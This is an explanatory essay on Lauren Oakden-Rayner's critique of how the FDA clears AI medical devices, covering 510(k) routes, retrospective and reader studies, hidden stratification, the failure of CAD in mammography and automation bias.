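# Lauren Oakden-Rayner on how the FDA clears AI medical devices

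## The critic, the FDA's routes to market and the evidence they ask for

Lauren Oakden-Rayner is an Australian radiologist and researcher who criticises how medical artificial intelligence reaches patients. Much of the criticism concerns the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, decides which medical AI products companies may sell. Oakden-Rayner's central claim is that the FDA clears AI systems on the basis of pre-clinical performance studies, which test how accurately the software handles a set of cases before it is used in treatment. These studies do not measure what happens to patients once doctors start using the software. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) connected this practice with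 an "implementation gap", the difference between how a system performs in tests before use and what it achieves in clinics.

Oakden-Rayner took a medical degree at Adelaide, became a fellow of the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists and wrote a popular blog on medical AI, according to The Conversation's author profile. Oakden-Rayner then held research posts in medical imaging at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, and helped to write SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, two sets of guidelines from 2020 on what the protocol and final report of a clinical trial involving AI should include. The criticism comes from someone who works in the field, and whose publications, as listed in the thesis, include a system for detecting hip fractures and a test of how a chest X-ray model changed radiologists' accuracy.

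In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner calls clinical testing the obvious solution and the randomised trial its gold standard, since a trial measures the effect of putting a system to use and so leaves little or no gap between testing and use. But trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, and Oakden-Rayner thinks it implausible that anyone will run enough of them to cover the AI systems already in use or on the way. Most of the thesis is therefore about the second-best option, making the tests before clearance better at predicting harm.

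### Risk classes and routes

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on its product's route to market, which depends on the product's risk. Congress set up this system in 1976, and the FDA's guidance document *The 510(k) Program* (2014) gives the legal definitions of the device classes. Class I devices need only general controls, which require the maker to register with the agency, label the product properly and follow good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that support life or carry a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and for which the FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls.

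A new device automatically falls into class III, however harmless it looks, unless its maker can get it out of that class in one of two ways.

The usual route to market is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law. The maker must show that its device has "substantial equivalence" to one already legally marketed, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use and, usually, the same technology. If the technology differs, the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Once cleared, the new device is placed in the same regulatory class as its predicate.

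The other route is De Novo, for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate, so the FDA assesses the device itself. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency grants a request if controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

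Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval, the most stringent route, which requires the maker to supply scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, every premarket approval requires clinical evidence, but only some 510(k) and De Novo submissions do.

In a blog post summarised by treszkai (2018) in *medical safety*, Oakden-Rayner also argued that medical AI becomes more dangerous as it moves from processing images, to reordering the queue of patients, to diagnosing and finally predicting without a doctor. The predicate system handles this progression badly if each product goes only a little further than the one before.

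### An imaging product goes through a 510(k)

A company whose software looks for signs of stroke on CT scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list would first need to find a predicate. The FDA gives each generic category of device a three-letter product code, and its *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* recommends searching by that code. There are plenty of candidates. The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes two stroke products under the same code, Methinks CTA Stroke and Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, cleared six days apart in August 2025. The company must name the device closest to its own in use and technology as its primary predicate. This is usually a recent device, though the rules also allow one that is no longer sold.

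Next the company writes its indications for use, which specify the condition, the patients, the part of the body and the clinical setting. The wording matters a lot because the company has to support only the claim it makes. A company claims much less for software that reorders a list of scans a radiologist will read anyway than for software that diagnoses stroke.

The company then compares its device side by side with the predicate on points such as intended use, target population, design and performance. The technology can differ if the company can show that the differences don't make the device less safe or effective. If the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, the FDA finds the device "not substantially equivalent", and the company has to try De Novo or premarket approval.

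The performance tests come fourth. For imaging software, this usually means running the program on stored scans for which experts have already determined the right answer. Sometimes there is a second experiment in which radiologists read the scans too. The FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* states that most devices cleared by this route need no clinical data, but this statement covers examination gloves as well as algorithms, so it doesn't mean that AI products go untested. Oakden-Rayner's complaint is about what the tests can show.

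If the FDA agrees that the two devices are equivalent, the company may start selling. Most companies' evidence reaches the public as a summary, which the FDA puts online 30 days after the decision. The summary contains no raw data and ends by concluding that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The FDA warns that these summaries leave out most of what a company may have submitted. This limits nearly all outside research on the subject, because a researcher who finds no prospective study in a summary cannot be sure that the FDA's reviewers saw none.

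The FDA regards proof that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing product, called the predicate, as a way of demonstrating safety and effectiveness. Kim (2026), in a law article, argues that the whole theory of substantial equivalence is incompatible with AI. The FDA's position seems defensible when the predicate had good evidence behind it, and much less so when it did not, since each new clearance can rely on the previous one. Some chains of clearances have a sound basis because they begin with a device that went through De Novo review. But *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues that traced many cleared AI devices back to predicates with no AI in them.

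### What each kind of study can show

The stroke software is a convenient way to tell the main study designs apart.

In a retrospective study, the researchers use images or records collected before the study began. They might gather 500 old CT scans, run the software on them and count how often it agrees with the known diagnosis. This measures the software's accuracy on those scans, but it doesn't show how a doctor would react to the alerts, and it shows little about how the software would perform at hospitals with different scanners or patients.

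In a reader study, doctors interpret a fixed set of cases. Researchers compare the doctors' performance with the software's, or compare how the doctors perform with and without it. They learn whether the software can improve a radiologist's reading under test conditions, where no patient's care depends on the answer. The cases are typically old, so a reader study is often retrospective as well.

In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients and collect data as care happens, under a plan fixed in advance. They can test whether the software remains accurate in routine conditions, which include blurred scans, night shifts and staff who may ignore it. If fewer stroke patients die after a hospital introduces the software, though, the researchers still cannot be sure why, because the hospital may, for example, have hired another neurologist in the same month.

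A randomised controlled trial deals with that problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the software. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the software. It is the only one of the four designs made to test whether patients do better because of the device.

Even then, what the researchers measure matters. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, distinguished patient-centred outcomes, such as death, major illness and the ability to manage daily life, from surrogates such as diagnostic accuracy. A trial could show that the stroke software alerts doctors ten minutes sooner without showing whether more patients recover well enough to walk out of hospital.

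### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Most of the evidence in a clearance summary for diagnostic software consists of a few measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag.

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 50 have cancer, a rate of 0.5%. This is within the range of 0.3% to 0.7% that Oakden-Rayner gives for screening. A program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 45 of the 50 women with cancer and 995 of the 9,950 without it. About 4% of the 1,040 flagged women have cancer.

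The program produces a score for each scan, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. With a stricter threshold, it might catch only 35 cancers (70% sensitivity) and raise 199 false alarms (98% specificity). A ROC curve plots the results at every threshold, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side, so this program's curve passes through the points (10%, 90%) and (2%, 70%). The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

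The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, which makes it useful for comparing programs. But a company can test its program on a collection in which half the scans show cancer and report an excellent AUC, leaving a clinic where cancer is rarer unaware that 24 of every 25 alerts will be false. A radiologist who answers yes or no produces a single point rather than a curve, so comparing doctors with software is harder than it looks.

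### How many devices, and by which route

Counts of authorised AI devices differ with the date and the method. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 up to 5 December 2025 and found that only three had been tested on patient-centred outcomes. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 up to the end of that month. Alshahrani's count, the newest, uses a copy of the FDA's list made in October 2026. It includes 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,433 date from before 2026. The FDA adds some devices to the list late, once it has published their summaries, which probably explains much of the gap between 1,357 and the counts of 1,430 and 1,433.

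In Alshahrani's data, 1,553 authorisations (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Radiology accounted for 76.2% of the total (78% in the earlier count by Abulibdeh and colleagues), and the 510(k) share was even higher within radiology, at 1,212 of 1,230. Twenty-two of the De Novo grants led to new product codes, under which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

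The headline total counts authorisations, so a new version of an old product can appear as a separate entry. Alshahrani merged such entries and got 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI functions. A program that cleans up a noisy MRI picture counts the same as one that looks for tumours, but Oakden-Rayner's argument applies much more strongly to the second. The FDA also says that its list is not comprehensive, because it finds devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in public documents.

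### The January 2026 guidance on decision support

Some medical software does not need FDA clearance because the 21st Century Cures Act does not count it as a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently check the basis for them.

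The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The FDA had previously wanted software to offer a choice of options rather than a single recommendation. It still holds that software giving a single recommendation fails the third condition, but it now says that it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) stresses that the agency kept its reading of the statute and relaxed its enforcement. It also points out that the agency never explains how a developer should decide what is "clinically appropriate".

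In the FDA's examples, a program may predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, but a program that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is subject to review. A program may also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation without review. If it analyses the scan to produce those findings, it remains a device under FDA oversight.

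The rules have not changed for the image-reading software that Oakden-Rayner mostly writes about. But the FDA now lets a related class of products reach doctors without first seeing even a retrospective test.

A day after the first version came out, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, as lawyers noted in JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. That guidance dated from December 2017, the month when, according to Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the FDA's "absence of regulations" for such software ended. The withdrawal may matter less than it seems to, because the reissued decision-support guidance still cites the international regulators' document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance among the policies the FDA intends to be consistent with.

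## Evidence before clearance: retrospective tests and reader studies

Oakden-Rayner has argued that a company can test its software carefully before clearance, meet every target and still miss the errors that would harm patients. The argument covers several kinds of test, and the simplest case is software that doesn't diagnose anything.

### SubtleMR and the quality of images

On 16 September 2019 the FDA cleared SubtleMR, a program from the Californian company Subtle Medical. It uses a neural network to reduce noise in MRI scans of the head, spine, neck and knee, and to sharpen head scans taken without contrast dye. Its predicate was ZOOM, a program that reduces noise with an older mathematical technique.

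The consulting firm Innolitics reproduces SubtleMR's clearance summary, which describes one retrospective study in two parts. For noise reduction, the signal-to-noise ratio in a chosen region of each scan had to rise by at least 5% on average, and the visibility of small structures had to stay within 0.5 points on a Likert scale (a rating scale such as poor to excellent). For sharpening, structures and their edges had to be sharper in at least 90% of the datasets. SubtleMR passed, but the summary doesn't include the number of scans or the actual scores.

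None of these criteria involves finding a disease. Oakden-Rayner argued in *The FDA has approved AI-based PET/MRI "denoising". How safe is this technology?* that a company should at least have to show that doctors can make diagnoses from the enhanced images.

An MRI scan usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a five-minute scan is too grainy to read. An enhancement program replaces the corrupted pixels with realistic ones, based on the thousands of scans in its training data. In Oakden-Rayner's example, a program correctly restored a dull layer and a bright layer in the scalp, which nearly every head has in the same place. But it also removed a black dot at the back of the neck, which was a small blood vessel. Small vessels vary in position, so fat was more likely at that spot. Radiologists rarely care about such a vessel, but many signs of disease are also small, rare and variable in position.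 Similar black dots are among the signs of amyloid angiopathy, a disease of the brain's blood vessels.

A radiologist who sees a grainy scan knows to repeat it, but has no such warning if the program has turned it into a clean image with the lesion missing. The neck image shows how an enhancer can fail in this way. It was a general illustration of the technique and did not come from SubtleMR, so it can't be used to estimate how often SubtleMR fails.

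Oakden-Rayner conceded that public summaries are often incomplete. Oakden-Rayner also acknowledged that SubtleMR takes standard-of-care scans, which are already good enough to read, and that radiologists can check the originals, but thought it "a bit silly" to assume that they would. Still, Oakden-Rayner saw little value in making readable scans prettier, and thought the real aim was to make fast scans usable. Subtle Medical's website already advertised four times faster imaging with SubtlePET, a similar product for PET scans that the FDA had cleared the year before. The summary for SubtlePET did not mention clinical testing either.

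Subtle Medical later sold a product for faster MRI. In February 2025 the FDA cleared SubtleHD, which accepts accelerated scans of any part of the body and has a later version of SubtleMR as one of its two predicates. The summary the FDA published is much more detailed than the one from 2019. The test data included scans taken in up to 80% less time than usual. Radiologists rated 205 image series before and after enhancement for noise, overall quality and diagnostic confidence, visibility of small structures, and artefacts. On most of these ratings, SubtleHD could pass if the enhanced images were "not statistically significantly different" from the originals. This standard is lenient because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

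Nobody measured whether the radiologists found disease. They also rated each enhanced series against the series it came from, so a lesion the fast scan failed to capture would be missing from both. The company did use a computer to compare enhanced fast scans with standard ones. On 97 pairs, one of three measures improved significantly and the other two got slightly worse, though not significantly. The company points out that patients may move between scans, and on 471 perfectly aligned pairs, all three measures improved.

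FDA staff, writing for themselves and not for the agency, have since described the same danger. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can widen the gap between how good an image looks and how much information it contains about the patient. They show a brain scan with an artificial lesion, reconstructed as if the scanner had worked at four and then eight times the speed. At eight times the speed, the lesion disappeared from both the conventional and AI images. The conventional image was obviously poor, but the AI image looked fit for diagnosis. By a standard measure of error, that AI image scored better than the conventional image at four times the speed, in which the lesion was still visible.

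They also cite a liver CT study by Jensen and colleagues, in which three readers gave AI-processed low-dose scans a higher average quality score than standard scans (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). But the readers found only 136 of 161 metastases (84.5%) on the AI-processed scans, against 159 (98.8%) on the standard ones. The lower dose may explain some or all of the difference, because the researchers changed the dose and the software together.

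Delfino and colleagues also explain why the FDA generally does not ask for such products to be tested on diagnosis. Most imaging devices have very general indications for use, and doctors use the images for so many purposes that a clinical study of each would be too burdensome. That is a good reason not to test every use, but it doesn't rule out testing a few dangerous conditions, an option Oakden-Rayner suggested in 2019. The liver study did this with 161 lesions and three readers.

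### Hidden stratification

A company that sells diagnostic software has to test how well it diagnoses, but a good average can conceal failure on the cases that matter most. Oakden-Rayner calls this problem hidden stratification. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, she and Dunnmon give the example of a hypothetical cancer detector that matches doctors overall but misses a rare, aggressive type. The invented numbers below show how this could happen in a test with 1,000 cancers, 50 of them aggressive.

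| | Found by doctors | Found by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive cancers (50) | 48 (96%) | 20 (40%) |
| Other cancers (950) | 902 (95%) | 930 (98%) |
| All cancers (1,000) | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

Doctors and AI each miss 50 of 1,000 cancers, so both have a sensitivity of 95%. But the doctors miss 2 aggressive cancers and the AI misses 30. If a delay of a few months matters little for most other cancers but shortens the lives of patients with aggressive ones, replacing the doctors with the AI would kill people, and no one could tell from the overall sensitivity.

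There are reasons to expect this pattern of errors. Doctors spend disproportionate time learning to recognise rare, dangerous diseases, and they suspect them readily. A program that learns "cancer" as a single category gets few examples of the aggressive type. Unless its developers weight errors by the harm they cause, its training also counts every miss equally.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a real example in collapsed lungs. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and an existing neural network, a DenseNet-121 that reproduced the well-known model CheXNet. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung,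 so patients without one usually still need help.

Oakden-Rayner then labelled by hand which test images showed a drain. The AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall result mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network had apparently learned to recognise drains as well as collapsed lungs.

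In other tests, the gaps were smaller or less dangerous. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner had helped to build found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. In a set of bone X-rays, a model did worst on degenerative joint disease (an AUC of 0.76, against 0.91 overall), which the researchers thought unlikely to matter because the condition is rarely urgent. These were all research models, so although the experiments show how an average could mislead a regulator, they are not evidence that the FDA has cleared a product with this fault.

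A commercial chest X-ray model later did much better on the same problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), which Oakden-Rayner co-authored, Seah, Tang and colleagues divided cases of collapsed lung into subgroups, including patients with and without drains. They reported an AUC of 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an especially dangerous form. They concluded that a comprehensively trained model "can be resilient to hidden stratification" in several important subgroups. So the problem is not inevitable, but they had to test the subgroups to show this.

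### Testing the dangerous subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want regulators to require this kind of test. Specialists would list the variants of a disease and identify those that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be handled badly by AI because they are rare, subtle or poorly labelled. A company would have to report its results for each of these "subsets of concern". For example, it would have to show that a collapsed-lung detector works on patients without drains, and that a fracture detector matches doctors on subtle fractures as well as obvious ones.

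Professional bodies such as the American College of Radiology could write the lists once and update them occasionally. A company with enough test cases would only need to add labels. Otherwise, it would have to look for more examples of the rare variant, which is cheaper than collecting thousands of random cases. The proposal fits within the existing 510(k) system, so it is much more practical than requiring trials of every product.

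Small samples are still a problem. Fifty aggressive cancers are enough to show that the hypothetical AI, which finds only 40% of them, performs badly. But if another AI missed five of the fifty and the doctors missed two, the difference could easily be due to chance. There are also too many possible variants to test them all, or, as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon joke, "subsets all the way down". They mention a skin-cancer dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out some important visual differences.

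Developers also can't list a variant that nobody has noticed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which is about finding subgroups when such labels are missing, points out that important failures don't always match the information developers already have. A patient's age and sex are easy to get from hospital records, but in the collapsed-lung experiment a radiologist had to look for the drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering images according to how the network represented them. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The method did not separate the subgroups of bone X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon present subgroup testing as a stopgap that does not replace trials and monitoring, partly because it cannot capture automation bias or the laboratory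 effect, which is doctors' tendency to behave differently in a test than at work.

### Averaging the doctors

In many reader studies, researchers compare an AI system with an "average" doctor, whose sensitivity and specificity are the means of all the doctors' sensitivities and specificities. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this makes doctors look worse than they are. They cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used such averages.

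Doctors with equal skill can differ in how readily they call a scan abnormal. Those who do so more readily catch more disease but also raise more false alarms. Both kinds of doctor can lie on the same ROC curve. The curve bulges upwards, so the point halfway between two doctors on it falls below it.

Suppose one doctor has a false-alarm rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 70%, and another has a false-alarm rate of 35% and a sensitivity of 90%. Both lie on the curve sensitivity = f^0.10, where f is the false-alarm rate. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted curves of this type. Suppose an AI system is slightly worse, with the curve sensitivity = f^0.12.

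| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity on the doctors' curve | Sensitivity of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (cautious doctor) | 70% | 66% |
| 19% (midway) | 85% | 82% |
| 35% (aggressive doctor) | 90% | 88% |

The AI is worse than each doctor at that doctor's own false-alarm rate, and its AUC is 0.89 against the doctors' 0.91. It appears better when compared with the average doctor, who has a false-alarm rate of 19% and a sensitivity of 80%, because at that false-alarm rate the AI finds 82% of the disease. Averaging penalises the doctors, but researchers don't need to average the AI's results because they have its whole ROC curve.

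Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's solution comes from meta-analysis, the set of methods for combining studies. They treat each doctor as a small study and fit a summary ROC curve through all the points. This requires only each doctor's counts of correct and incorrect calls. The estimated margin of error accounts for the number of doctors as well as the number of cases.

They applied the new method to several famous papers. In a skin-cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the AI's curve, but the new method gave the dermatologists an AUC of 0.97, against 0.94 for the AI. The CheXNet study reported that AI significantly outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Its main problem was its small sample of four radiologists and about 60 pneumonia cases. The radiologists' AUC was 0.73, with a margin of error from 0.66 to 0.83, which included the AI's 0.77.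 For a study of knee MRI, the new method largely confirmed the original finding of no clear difference between doctors and AI.

The geometric argument is sound wherever doctors differ mainly in how cautious they are. The exact AUCs are less certain, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the doctors' results off published charts and had to assume the curve's shape where there were no results.

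All the examples come from research papers, so it is also unclear how much this problem affects FDA submissions. Researchers can avoid averaging points by asking each doctor to score every case, sometimes out of 100, which produces a full ROC curve for each doctor. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, who say regulators have tacitly endorsed this approach, object that radiologists normally report a lung nodule as present or absent, so an experiment with a 100-point scale may not reflect how they work.

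### A reader study that Oakden-Rayner co-authored

Oakden-Rayner does not reject reader studies altogether, and co-wrote one with 16 others. *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without help from an AI model. The model's maker, Harrison.ai, presents the study on its website as evidence.

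Hospital Healthcare reported that with the model's help, radiologists became more accurate on 102 clinical findings, 80% of the total, and were statistically no worse on another 19. The model alone beat unassisted radiologists on 117 of 124 findings. Testing radiologists with the model is more useful than testing the software alone, since doctors could ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

But the study was retrospective, and a count of findings gives a trivial abnormality the same weight as a collapsed lung. The researchers said further work was under way to confirm that the model was useful in clinical practice.

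### Thin summaries and weak evidence

Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford surveyed the evidence behind 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021), they found that companies had tested most of the devices only on retrospective data, and many at only one or two sites. To show why the number of sites matters, they tested a Stanford model for detecting collapsed lungs on patients from two other institutions. It was almost 10% less accurate there, and in Boston it was more accurate for white patients than for Black patients.

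A larger 2025 survey of 903 devices found clinical performance studies for 505 of them (55.9%), according to Hayes (2025) in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*.

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute replied to this kind of criticism in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish rigour (the quality of a company's tests) from transparency (how much of that testing the public can see). A preprint on the same distinction, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, argues that critics sometimes infer weak tests when the problem is limited disclosure. The preprint's evidence includes "unwritten rules" that its authors learned while developing FDA-cleared devices.

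In Diab and Lotter's experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites whose data wasn't used to train the AI, with patients who represent the intended population. They also suspect that nearly all companies with AI tools for measuring things on scans have tested them on real patients' data, even when the public summary doesn't mention it. Carey reports both claims in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. Developers are well placed to know what the FDA asks for, but outsiders can't check their account against confidential submissions, and developers have an interest in the system's reputation.

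The distinction is still fair, and some critics accept it. Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose survey found only three devices tested on patient-centred outcomes, acknowledge that they may have missed unpublished studies by manufacturers. They say the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", in remarks quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

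The reply is strongest against claims that companies tested their products at too few sites or on too few kinds of patient. It is much weaker against Oakden-Rayner's criticism, because Diab and Lotter agree that companies rely largely on retrospective tests for AI that assists radiologists. They think this is acceptable for assistive products, but want prospective studies for software that interprets scans on its own. They also recommend mandatory reporting checklists for 510(k) summaries and an independent database of test results.

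Their position on image enhancement is close to Oakden-Rayner's in 2019. They argue that some measures used to test such software do not fully capture whether its images are good enough for diagnosis, and they want reader studies for every AI product of this kind. SubtleHD has already had a reader study, but the radiologists in it only rated the images. Requiring reader studies would meet Oakden-Rayner's objection only if the readers had to look for disease.

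## Evidence from clinics: the case for prospective trials

Oakden-Rayner's main evidence that a device can perform well in tests without helping patients comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. Most American screening centres adopted it before anyone knew whether it helped in practice.

### How CAD failed in mammography

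R2 Technology made the first CAD product for mammograms, the M1000 ImageChecker. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the agency's advisers that the device could pick out 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review. The FDA approved it in June 1998 and said the device might reduce the number of women whose cancer was diagnosed late because a radiologist had missed it.

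The FDA's database shows that the ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the strictest route, so the 510(k) system did not cause the problem. The problem was the kind of evidence. The early studies were laboratory tests of how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Reader studies also looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published after the approval, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. They identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it, although they recalled more healthy women (23.9% with CAD and 16.9% without).

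In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

In 2007, Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, when seven of the facilities introduced CAD. In a later study of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it.

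| | Film, before CAD | Film, after CAD | Digital, without CAD | Digital, with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the film study, the increase in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity could not. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports the researchers' estimate that for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, doctors recalled 156 healthy women and did 14 unnecessary biopsies.

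Only seven facilities had adopted CAD in that study, and their radiologists were still getting used to it. But *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), a larger study of film mammograms, reached much the same conclusion. It covered more than 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. Specificity was again lower with CAD, and the invasive cancers found were no smaller or less advanced.

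In a separate analysis, the digital study excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results didn't change. It also compared 107 radiologists' own readings with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This is the most worrying result in the CAD literature, but it comes from a subgroup, and the radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases.

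In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner says that CAD's good pre-clinical results did not lead to clinical benefit and that CAD may have caused harm. The first claim is well supported for the United States. The evidence of harm is stronger for the extra recalls and biopsies in the film studies than for the missed cancers in the digital study.

A randomised trial in England tested CAD in a different role and had a better result. English screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two without it. The trial randomised 31,057 women at three centres, and the two methods found virtually the same number of cancers. The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Apparently, CAD could replace a second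 reader in England even though it didn't help single readers in America.

### The laboratory effect and automation bias

Oakden-Rayner argues that a reader study might mislead a regulator partly because doctors behave differently under test conditions, which is known as the laboratory effect.

In a 2008 experiment by David Gur and colleagues in Pittsburgh, nine radiologists performed better when interpreting mammograms in the clinic than when rereading them later under test conditions. If this is generally true, laboratory comparisons of doctors and software underestimate the doctors' performance.

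The effect can also make software look more helpful than it is. In the reader study above, about a quarter of the cases had cancer, so it was worth looking carefully at every mark. In a screening clinic, the software makes about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer it marks, according to NIH. A radiologist with a pile of mammograms to read will probably start dismissing marks quickly. Fenton and colleagues similarly suggested in Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists in practice may not follow the instructions for using CAD as strictly as those in a study do.

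The other reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on the standard scale for breast imaging, with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

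| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after bad advice. The experiment was done in a laboratory, and the 30% error rate in the later suggestions was high, so we can't use the study to estimate how often automation bias harms patients. But it does show that a doctor's presence is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An earlier reader study of CAD found that radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions if the software had not marked them.

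A reader study can detect automation bias if its cases include enough of the software's mistakes. But a radiologist's trust may grow over months of mostly correct advice, and a study that lasts a few days will miss that.

### Removing the doctor

The difference between triage and autonomous diagnosis helps explain why Oakden-Rayner warned in 2018 about increasingly independent software. If triage software wrongly puts a stroke patient at the bottom of the list, the patient waits longer, but a radiologist still reads the scan. If autonomous software wrongly classifies the patient as healthy, there may be no one to correct the error. Oakden-Rayner was also concerned about scale, and pointed to a symptom-checking app that Britain's National Health Service was already using to advise people whether to go to hospital.

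A more recent example is the "normal detector", a program that finds healthy chest X-rays and reports them without a radiologist. Most of the affected patients have nothing wrong with them, but the program has to rule out every disease a chest X-ray can show, including the rare and dangerous ones. Bjarnason's *No Doctor Required* quotes a 2023 post of the same name, in which Oakden-Rayner objects that the label suggests "the model is only responsible for low risk findings". Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon had already said in 2019 that such a product should have to show that it doesn't miss serious disease.

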